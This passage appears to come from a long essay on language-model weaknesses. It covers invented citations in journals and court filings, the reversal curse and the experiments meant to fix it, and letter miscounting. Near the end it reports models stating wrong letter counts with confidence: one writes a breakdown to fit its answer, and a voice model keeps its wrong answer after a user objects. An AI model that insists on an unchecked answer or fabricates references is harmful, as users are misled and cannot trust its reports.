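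For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in a single month as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, an identifier for papers in a medical index, and left out the other 23%. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so they could count an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. They also didn't measure how many invented references their method missed. Their total is better read as a minimum, and its growth from year to year is more informative than its size.

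Neither study can establish that a language model wrote any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Some references may come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers, but paper mills can use language models too.

Even specialists in language models publish invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology and checked the suspicious references by hand. Twenty papers from 2024 (0.28%) contained at least one invented reference, compared with 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7%. Sakai and colleagues warn against punishing authors automatically, because a false entry may have come from a search engine or reference software. In 2026, final checks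 for one of these conferences found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

Reviewers and publishers catch few of the false references. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints with hallucinated references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet study. Automatic checking is hard because real references also contain mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones.

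Courts have the same problem with invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court punished a New York lawyer for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Three years later Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the city's most prominent firms, admitted that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a filing. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases worldwide involving such material. The database includes a case only if a judge or an opponent notices the problem and a court mentions it, so the count rises when people check filings more carefully as well as when they use AI more. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with the same tools, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

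### How totals can rise while rates fall

The number of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from language models, what share of those are invented, and what share of the invented ones the authors fail to remove. Of these, only the share that is invented is a property of the model.

To use hypothetical figures, suppose authors take 100,000 references from models in one year. If 20% are invented and authors miss a quarter of those, 5,000 reach print. Some years later, authors take 2 million references from better models, which invent only 4%. But authors have come to trust the models and now miss half of the invented references, so 40,000 reach print. The models' error rate has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, but the number of invented references in print has risen eightfold. Bender's worry that people would stop checking a chatbot that is usually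 right concerns the last of the three factors, the share of invented references that authors miss.

The timing of the real increase suggests that something like this has happened. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, running on GPT-3.5, which invented references about three times as often as GPT-4 did in Walters and Wilder's test. Yet both large studies found the sharpest rise only from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that typically pass between submission and publication, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. That would explain a delay until mid-2023, but not the additional year. Preprints, which appear online within days, also show the late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers began to rely on models for references once the models could search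 the web. If so, invented references became common in print because the tools had become good enough for people to use them.

For the same reason, a rise or fall in published cases would be weak evidence of what models can do. Tests of the models themselves are better evidence, and in those the error has shrunk most where developers let a model search, check its work or decline to answer. Without those options, a model asked for an obscure reference still tends to make one up.

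Invented references can also become harder to recognise once they are published. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of papers that don't exist but have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Developers train new models on many of the citing papers, and a model will learn an invented title that appears in enough reference lists the same way it learns a real one.

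## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has stored but can recall in only one direction. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't identify Cruise when asked about her son. This differs from inventing the title of an obscure dissertation, which usually happens because the model never stored the real one. People disagree about whether one-way recall shows that the model has stored text instead of knowledge.

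### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They began with invented people, since no model could have read about them. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of sentences about these people. For 30 of the people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate texts, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts work both ways. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

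The test questions used new wordings. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

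A model can score zero even if it gives the right name a slightly raised probability, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities. After a description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the same set. This was true of all four sizes of GPT-3 they tried, from 350 million parameters upwards. More training text didn't help the smallest one, and a model from Meta's Llama family failed in the same way.

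The order of words in an instruction mattered just as much. Three Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, the models got less than 7% right, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on real people, using the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. When asked for each celebrity's mother and father, GPT-4 named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though it had ten attempts per question and one right answer counted as a success. GPT-4 therefore failed on roughly 1,050 facts that it had stated in the other direction.

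The celebrity test is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training text named each parent and child. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama models with no post-training were also much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

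### Two reactions

Marcus was delighted with the paper and wished he had thought of it. He thought it showed the same lack of rules with variables that he had criticised in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He traced the criticism back to a 1988 article in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a mind able to think of *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to think of *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus also thinks people pay too little attention to failures. For example, 3, 5 and 7 fit the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 disproves it.

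The comparison is partly fair, because one clear failure does refute the claim that language models always draw the simple consequences of what they have learned. But the prediction-only view depends on the much stronger claim that they never do.

The writer Andrew Mayne challenged the finding in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* According to people who discussed his post, he fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on whole sentences linking Tom Cruise to a made-up item, and the model could then sometimes name Cruise when asked about the item. The same method reportedly failed with an invented name. One of the researchers behind the original paper replied that they had also trained on whole sentences, and that training on a single name could make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. The original experiment rules this out for its own results by comparing the correct name with random ones.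 To make the same comparison, Mayne would have needed several famous names, each linked to a different item.

The researchers conceded that Cruise was a poor example, because his mother goes by more than one name. GPT-4 might have failed on "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" but done better with another version of her name. This problem doesn't affect the other 1,572 pairs much.

Berglund and colleagues meant each description in their experiment to fit exactly one person, so "A is B" does imply "B is A" there. This answers some readers' objection that the implication doesn't always hold, as when "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple".

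### Why predicting B after A doesn't teach A after B

The most likely cause is the direction in which these models learn. A left-to-right model computes the probability of a text of *L* tokens as a product, with one factor for each token:

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Every factor predicts a token from the tokens *before* it. Take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", about another of the invented people, and treat each name as one token for simplicity. Training on this sentence consists of three predictions:

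| What the model has read | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Uriah Hawthorne |
| Uriah Hawthorne | composed |
| Uriah Hawthorne composed | *Abyssal Melodies* |

To answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the model needs a high value for P(Uriah Hawthorne | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?). None of the three predictions trains this probability. The model predicts the composer's name only once, at the start, with nothing before it, so training makes the name a little more likely in general but doesn't link it to the title.

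Berglund and colleagues suggest that when the model learns the sentence, training probably adjusts its internal representation of Hawthorne to include something about the title. Adjusting the representation of the title as well would be reasonable, but training doesn't do so because it wouldn't improve the prediction at hand. Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of language models, gave a similar account in the discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong. He described the mechanism as a lookup table with an entry that leads from A to B, where going from B to A would require a separate entry.

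*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure in very small networks to asymmetric weights. Training strengthens the connection from A to B without necessarily strengthening the one from B to A. In a simplified one-layer network, the forward answer can become almost certain while the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a random guess.

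The forward predictions do contain the information needed for the reverse question, though. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

A system would find Hawthorne if it went through all the composers it knew and checked how strongly each name led to *Abyssal Melodies*. A model that answers immediately has no step in which to do this, but it can do something similar by writing out candidates first. People found that GPT-4 could sometimes identify Pfeiffer's son if the prompt told it to list celebrities and their mothers until it found the answer. One forum reader also got the weaker GPT-3.5 to pick out Cruise from a list of similar actors. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the model can use a fact it learned in one direction to answer the reverse question once the right name is in the text.

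### Recalling a fact and reading it

GPT-3 models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues included the sentences about invented people in the question, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, with 350 million parameters, which scored 97% in one. Even that model could therefore reverse facts in its prompt that the largest, with 175 billion parameters, couldn't reverse from memory.

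This happens because a fact from training is stored only as adjustments to the model's parameters, and the model has to retrieve it starting from whatever the question mentions. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use the text itself, which contains both names.

Berglund and colleagues conclude that models can make the deduction. That may be too generous, since a model could pass their test by copying the half of the sentence that the question leaves out. Marcus calls such successes template matching and thinks nobody should have to supply the fact in the question. But the template worked for names that were new to the model, which is much of what he means by a rule with variables. The safest conclusion is that the model can interpret the reversed question but has trouble finding the answer in its parameters.

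The same experiments also count against the simplest version of the "stored text" reading. When the name and description came in the same order as in training, the fine-tuned GPT-3 got 96.7% of newly worded prompts right. It would have failed on these if it had stored each fact only as an exact phrase. One forum reader thought models seemed to do that, and so looked more like stochastic parrots than expected. The model had stored an association between a description and a name that survived rewording but worked in only one direction, which is less than most people would call knowing who someone is.

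### Training on reversed text

If the missing prediction causes the problem, supplying it should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both as written and backwards. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but questions about her use the normal order. So they also tried reversing the text while keeping the words in order within each name, or within chunks of text cut at random.

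They repeated the experiment on invented people with a Llama model of 7 billion parameters. When the name had come before the description in training, the model never recalled the name from the description after ordinary fine-tuning, but did so 99% of the time with the reversed chunks. When the description had come first, its recall of the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%. Keeping only names intact gave 90% recall for names but only 6% for descriptions, because the descriptions were still scrambled.

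The gains were much smaller for real celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, using about the same amount of computing for each. When given a celebrity's parent and asked to name the child, the ordinary model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for 3.9% of the questions, and the best reverse-trained model did so for 10.4%. Models this small learn few such facts, and neither got above 4% in the easier direction, from celebrity to parent.

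Another of their experiments shows that such a repair can be narrow. They used biographies of invented people, each starting with the person's name and then giving details such as the date of birth. After training on reversed text that kept names intact, a model could produce the full name 99% of the time from all six details, but 0% of the time from the birth date alone. The name comes near the end of the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to predict it from all the details together.

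A supporter of the prediction-only view would expect this, since fixing one error left a similar one. But someone who traces each error to a removable cause can explain it too, because the training still never required the model to predict a name from a date alone. The two disagree about whether supplying each missing prediction counts as a repair. Forum readers had already argued about this before anyone ran the experiment. One thought that reversed text would obviously work but would sidestep the interesting question of why learning a fact in one order doesn't carry over to the other.

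### Models that fill in blanks

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, rather than learning from left to right. Masked diffusion models also write this way, starting from a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time. When either kind of model trains on "____ composed *Abyssal Melodies*", it has to predict the composer from the title, which a left-to-right model doesn't have to do with this sentence.

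Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, compared two diffusion models with three left-to-right models. They fine-tuned each on facts in one order and then asked for the answers in both. These are the results for one of their data sets, T-REx, which consists of general facts about people and things:

| Model | Type | Trained order | Reverse order |
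|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | Diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream, 7 billion | Diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream's developers built it from a left-to-right model, which may be why it does worse than LLaDA.

Filling in blanks doesn't fully explain these results, because the blank comes before the title in the training sentence but after it in a reversed sentence such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is ____". Jeon and colleagues worked out how the learning could carry over in a one-layer network. In that network, a visible word B supports the answer A by α × Y, where Y measures how strongly B predicts A, wherever the two words appear, and α measures how strongly the blank attends to B's position. Training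 on one order raises Y, which also increases the support for A in the reversed order, provided that the blank still attends to B.

They tested this by changing how the network represents positions. On ten-token sequences, a one-layer network answered 11.5% of the reversed questions correctly when word order affected the stored evidence as well as attention. It answered 43.1% correctly with the scheme most current models use, which applies position only to attention, and 99.8% with a scheme that disturbs attention even less. A left-to-right network of similar size answered none correctly. So the reversal curse comes from the order in which most language models learn to predict tokens, not from a general limit on neural networks or even on networks that learn only from text.

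### A sentence that adds no information

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary left-to-right training and didn't reverse any text. They added sentences that say nothing new. They paired up 200 real first names at random as 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model of 1 billion parameters on three kinds of questions and answers:

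1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The model saw this six times as often as the others.)
2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

The second and third kinds are the "identity bridge". They are true whoever Alice married, and no training sentence gives Alice as the answer to a question about Bob. Yet when Ma and colleagues asked the model to name each husband's wife, it got about 50% right. When trained on the husbands alone, it got none right. The results were similar for parents and children.

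To answer correctly, the model has to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person and apply what it learned about one to the other. That looks more like using a fact than repeating a text. Of these remedies, this one is probably the best evidence against the claim that a left-to-right model can only store sentences.

However, the method is fragile. Replacing the second sentence with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" brought the reverse score back to zero, and the model instead learned to output that the wife of Bob is Bob. The length of the names also mattered. The model got nearly everything right when single-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10% right with three-token names. A person who could work out who Bob's wife is could do so however long her name was.

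### Two entries for one fact

The remedies change what models answer, but they don't show whether a model now has one fact that it can use in both directions or two separate items. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They write a fact as "A > B", where A is the source, B is the target and ">" stands for a relation, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The reverse question gives the model B and asks for A. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, so that the models could learn that the relation is reversible, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

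They compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training on blanks. One used a BERT-style masked model. The other used a left-to-right model, showing it each sentence with blanks and then having it write out the complete sentence. Ordinary training scored close to zero on the reverse questions. They then repeated both kinds of training on blanks, changing only that the source was never blanked out.

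| Data set | Masked model | Left-to-right model with blanks | Either model, source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Seeing A next to B, even with attention in both directions, therefore didn't help the model answer the reverse question unless it sometimes had to predict A during training. Likewise, the forward question required training to predict B. In a further test, a masked model couldn't complete "A > ____" when B was never masked during training, although B was visible in every training example.

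Coda-Forno and colleagues next compared the internal activity of the two repaired models when they answered a forward question and its reverse. If a model had one representation of the fact, the two patterns of activity should have been close together, but they weren't. A fixed transformation might still have connected them, much as a fixed shift takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" in some older models of word meaning. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognize whether a step between two patterns led from a fact to its own reverse or to some other fact. In the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't tell the reverse from an unrelated fact. In the masked model, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source. Both results are consistent with the models storing the two directions as separate entries.

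The theory of Jeon and colleagues fits this better than it may seem. Their network uses the same stored evidence for different word orders, but not for different directions of recall. It has one number for how strongly B points to A and another for how strongly A points to B, and training it to fill in blanks increases both.

Critics can use this finding even though the behaviour is fixed. A printer can correct a word in the English–French half of a dictionary and leave the mistake in the French–English half. If a repaired model works like that, its correct answers in the two directions are separate learned responses, and neither shows that the model has grasped the relation between them. A test that looks only at answers would miss the difference, but it might still matter in practice, because changing the fact in one direction would leave the other as it was. Berglund and colleagues mention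 that when researchers edited a stored fact in ordinary, unrepaired models, the change didn't carry over to the other direction.

There are good reasons for caution here. The classifier could detect only simple, linear connections, and Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a more complicated one might exist. They compared activity on just 20 facts. They also checked whether the models had merely learned that "femp" and "glon" go together, by asking what glon are more dangerous than. The models never answered "femp", so they had learned the direction of the relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues admit that someone could call this real generalisation and treat the number of entries as an implementation detail.

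The identity bridge is also hard to fit into the dictionary picture. In that experiment, the model was sometimes trained to predict Alice, but never from a question about Bob, so its training data didn't contain the reverse entries. It still got about half of them right. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to learn whether it had linked the two directions or found another way to fill in the missing entries.

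### Recall in reverse order by people

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues point out that we recite the alphabet or a poem more slowly in reverse, and they cite several psychological studies with similar results. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing how the material was laid out affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different mechanisms for the two. Other research found that primates often fail to apply what they learned in one order to the reverse order.

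In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, GPT-4 in March 2024 could give the line of the American national anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". It got the reverse question wrong, which asked for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", even though both questions concern the same pair of lines. Many people would also have to sing the anthem up to that point to recall the earlier line.

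But reciting a sequence backwards is a different task from reversing a fact about two people. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask one group who Tom Cruise's mother is and a separate group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, since the first question gives away the answer to the second. A forum reader predicted that people, like GPT-4, would do worse on the second question, because they remember such facts as facts about the celebrity. That seems plausible, and it would make GPT-4's uneven scores less strange. It wouldn't explain why models scored zero on reversed facts about invented people. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect that stark, in which learning a fact in one order doesn't help at all with recalling it in the other.

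### Newer models and written reasoning

Most of the leading models still learn from left to right, so the cause remains. Jeon and colleagues included Qwen 3.5, a 2026 Alibaba model and the most recent left-to-right model in these experiments, to see whether its reasoning training helps. On their three sets of facts, it scored between 81% and 100% in the trained order and between 0% and 3% in reverse. Reasoning training therefore doesn't by itself make stored facts reversible. However, they limited the model's answers to 32 tokens, so the experiments don't show how it would do if it had room to write out its reasoning.

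Written reasoning could help a lot with well-known people. A model with room for thousands of tokens can list actors and recall each one's mother, much as GPT-4 did when users told it to, and each step uses the direction it learned. This would fail if the model never listed the right actor, so the remaining errors should involve obscure people. A web search would avoid the problem entirely, because it puts the fact in the prompt.

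These experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the 2026 papers, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 still fail. In the 2023 tests with invented people, model size alone made no difference. For real people, a larger and more varied training text will state more facts in both orders, which would hide the weakness without removing it. Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test, because so many articles about the reversal curse have named Cruise as Pfeiffer's son that a new model has probably learned that direction too.

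## Counting letters in words

The reversal curse comes from the order in which a model learns to predict tokens. The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that tokens hide how a word is spelled. Critics reply that models do learn to spell, and that a system that couldn't see the letters should at least notice that it couldn't.

### What the model receives

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* The model receives only three numbers, such as 311, 1,604 and 19,820 (invented examples), and nothing about 19,820 shows that "berry" contains two Rs. To count the Rs in one step, the model must have learned that the tokens contain zero, one and two Rs, and must add these up before it writes anything.

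A language model can learn which letters make up a token only from other text. Some texts spell words out, as dictionaries and spelling lists do. Tokenizers also split a word differently when it has a typo or an unusual ending, so a model that predicts many such variants gets indirect evidence about the letters inside each token.

Models learn a good deal this way. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked models to spell single tokens. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters spelled 94% of them perfectly, while Amber, with 6.7 billion, spelled 59%. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters.

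Asked directly how many Rs are in "strawberry", most models in 2024 answered 2. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a remedy, which is to have the model write out the letters first. Each letter in "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" is then a separate token in the text, so the model no longer has to recall which letters "berry" contains. When a user asked ChatGPT to list the letters and then count the Rs in its list, it answered 3.

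### Which words cause errors

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 words and asked them to count how many times each letter occurred in each word, without writing out any steps. They marked a word wrong if any of its letter counts was wrong. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and most models got more than half wrong. The table shows how strongly errors correlated with four properties of a word, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

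| Property of the word | Correlation with GPT-4o's errors | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repeated letters | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Length in letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| How common the word is | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |

The models rarely listed letters that a word didn't contain. Most of their mistakes involved letters that occur more than once, and they usually counted too few. When a letter occurred twice, it made little difference whether both copies were in the same token. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting, not tokenization.

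The last row of the table fits poorly with the training-statistics view, under which we would expect more errors on rare words. But the low counts may fit that view. Most letters occur once in a word or not at all, so Fu and colleagues suggest that models may tend to give the counts that were most common in training.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) also required immediate answers, and tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, and the average was 77%. The number of tokens again made almost no difference to GPT-4o's counts. GPT-4o did worse when asked for a letter's position, answering correctly 63% to 65% of the time, and its accuracy on this task fell as the token containing the letter got longer. The tokenizer explanation predicts this drop, since a longer token hides the order of more letters.

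The number of tokens in a word only weakly affects how well models count its letters, but this is poor evidence against the idea that tokenization causes the errors. The model doesn't receive individual letters whether a word is split into two tokens or four, so comparing such words doesn't test how well it counts when it does receive them.

In a more direct test, Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, fed models words as single-letter tokens and found that they counted no better. The models could still judge whether a film review was favourable when they received it letter by letter, which suggests that lack of practice with such input wasn't the cause. Xu and Ma therefore reject the tokenizer explanation. A more modest conclusion is that counting in one step is hard for these models even when they receive each letter separately.

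Writing out the steps helps with both difficulties. Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o to count a given letter in 500 randomly chosen words. It was correct 82% of the time, and nearly always when they had it reason first. The words were not well-known test examples, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Extra training had a much narrower benefit. Xu and Ma fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on letter counts, which raised its accuracy on that task from 35% to 70%. But its accuracy at counting the *distinct* letters in a word fell from 58% to 35%. Proponents of the prediction-only view would expect fixing one error to leave related ones in place. The new errors may also be a side effect of narrow training, which slightly lowered the model's scores on several unrelated tests.

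### Models that read single characters

A fairer test of the tokenizer explanation is to train a model on single characters from the start. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on about the same amount of text. One model in each pair processed ordinary tokens, and the other processed bytes, the units in which computers store text. In English text, a byte is normally one letter, space or punctuation mark.

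They used CUTE, a set of spelling and editing tasks from Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024). The tasks don't include counting, but they do depend on which letters are where. The largest byte model, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 99.9% overall, while the matching token-based model scored 80.8%. Even the smallest byte model, with about 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%.

The most informative result concerns the token model alone. Some tasks used ordinary words, and others used random strings such as "bdj". These are the scores of the two largest models:

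| Task | Token model, ordinary words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the word | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Insert a letter | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Swap two letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100% |

Random strings were much easier for the token model than real words, although the training-statistics view predicts that they should be harder because they are less familiar. A tokenizer has few long tokens that match a random string, so it presumably breaks the string into single letters or short pieces, which lets the model identify what to delete. The model could therefore follow the instruction, but often couldn't apply it to a word when the tokens hid its letters. This is strong evidence for the tokenizer explanation, at least for editing.

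However, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on similar tasks, and other experiments suggest that such training matters a lot. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting Olmo 3, an open token-based model, into one that reads bytes. The original scored 56.9% on CUTE and the byte version scored 78.6%. But the original rose to 72.9% when it got the same extra training without the conversion, so most of the gain came from the training. About 0.04% of the extra training text consisted of letter exercises, and the developers found that without them, byte models didn't learn the skill in such a short training run.

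*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) tested another byte model, which spelled words more accurately than a comparable token model (97.3% against 91.5%). But it was less accurate at identifying whether a word contained a given letter (59.8% against 66.7%, where guessing would score 50%). Access to the letters makes these tasks learnable, but a model still has to learn how to use them.

### Does the model have the right count inside?

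Some researchers think models find the right count and then fail to write it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count a letter that appeared once, twice or three times in a word. The models scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Versions of Gemma and Qwen without post-training almost always answered "1".

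Datta and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. At the last token of the word, the classifiers recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. The last layers shifted probability away from the right answer and towards the model's usual guess. If the model represents the count at that point, its wrong answer is poor evidence of what it computed.

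A classifier can succeed without a count, though, by using clues such as the word's length, since a word with three copies of a letter is usually long. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared their classifiers with predictions based only on such clues. In their first test, the classifier for letter counts beat these predictions in only 2 of 16 models. When they chose words for which the clues were much less useful, the classifier beat them in 14 of the 16, by at most 26 percentage points.

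On these new words, the classifiers were still about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. But each classifier had learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model had seen three. Acharya and colleagues found that much of the information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters was in the stored representation of its tokens before the network did any further processing. Models clearly store some spelling, but the evidence that they also finish the count and then discard it is weaker than Datta and colleagues suggest.

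### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

The "strawberry" question became a popular joke about chatbots in 2024. That September OpenAI released o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry". It answered 3 after about 22 seconds of reasoning, according to the *Primer*.

Jokes about letter counting returned when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, this time about the word "blueberry". The sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly output that the word has three Bs, despite his objections. Sherwood News reported that GPT-5 also included Indiana and Illinois in a list of states with an R in their names.

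GPT-5 was a system of several models, with software that chose between a quick answer and longer reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this software had broken down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". But the blogger minimaxir (2025) got the same error by sending the question straight to GPT-5 Chat, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

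He asked ten models about "strawberry" 100 times each, and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. He then asked about "blueberry" 274 times. Most models still had perfect scores, including some that did no separate reasoning, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. It had apparently learned the answer for one word without learning to count letters in a very similar one, as the prediction-only view would suggest. The other models' success shows that this isn't a general limit on language models.

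*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes that November on variants of the "strawberry" question, including ones with an extra R or a made-up word. The examples came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

In September 2026, a video showed ChatGPT's voice mode saying that "seventeen" has three Es. It spelled the word correctly but still said three, and kept that answer when the user objected. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee said the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so. The model's lack of direct access to individual letters can't fully explain this error, because it had just spelled the word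 out.

None of the controlled studies above tested GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026. Since GPT-4o was nearly perfect on random words when it wrote out its reasoning, a leading model should rarely miscount the letters in an unfamiliar word if it spells the word out first. It is much less certain how often leading models miscount when they answer immediately. Acharya and colleagues tested open models in November 2026, but these had at most 14 billion parameters. Without writing out its reasoning, the largest almost always named a word's last letter correctly but counted letters less reliably.

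### Knowing when to spell the word out

In their best reply, critics grant that the letters are hidden from the model. A person who knew they couldn't see a word's letters would spell the word out from memory or admit to guessing. A model that confidently answers "three" does neither, although spelling the word out would often have produced the right answer. These critics excuse the miscount but argue that the confidence shows the model doesn't know its own limits.

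Xu and Ma found that models trained specially for programming solved the problem perfectly when told to write a Python program that counted the letters. When simply asked the question, the models didn't write a program and often failed.

Newer models use a good method more often, but not reliably. In minimaxir's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 spelled out "blueberry" without being told to, and Sonnet 4 checked each letter in turn. GPT-5 Chat tended to give the answer first and then a breakdown to match, once listing "blueberrby" as the third B. Sometimes it spelled the word correctly partway through and corrected itself.

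Giving a model room to reason doesn't guarantee a sensible method either. In the working for one of its wrong answers, gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote that the answer was probably 1 and that it should "probably just answer". *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) advertised GPT-5 as a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". The "seventeen" conversation suggests that OpenAI's products still sometimes got this choice wrong a year later, even after a user had objected several times.

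Training plausibly explains the overconfidence. People who can see the letters answer questions about short words immediately, and they wrote nearly all the text that models learn from. A model that imitates them will do the same unless later training teaches it to spell out the word first. Models that learn this habit will make fewer mistakes, but the habit alone doesn't show that they know why they need it.

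Being unaware of one's own limits also does not imply a failure to understand words. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, and most people do not notice it until someone shows them how to find it. The comparison is imperfect, because people who learn that they have misread something can usually look again. The voice model had the letters of "seventeen" available and still repeated the wrong number, which is better evidence of a failure to reason than any miscount made in one step.

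## Arithmetic from single digits to long multiplication

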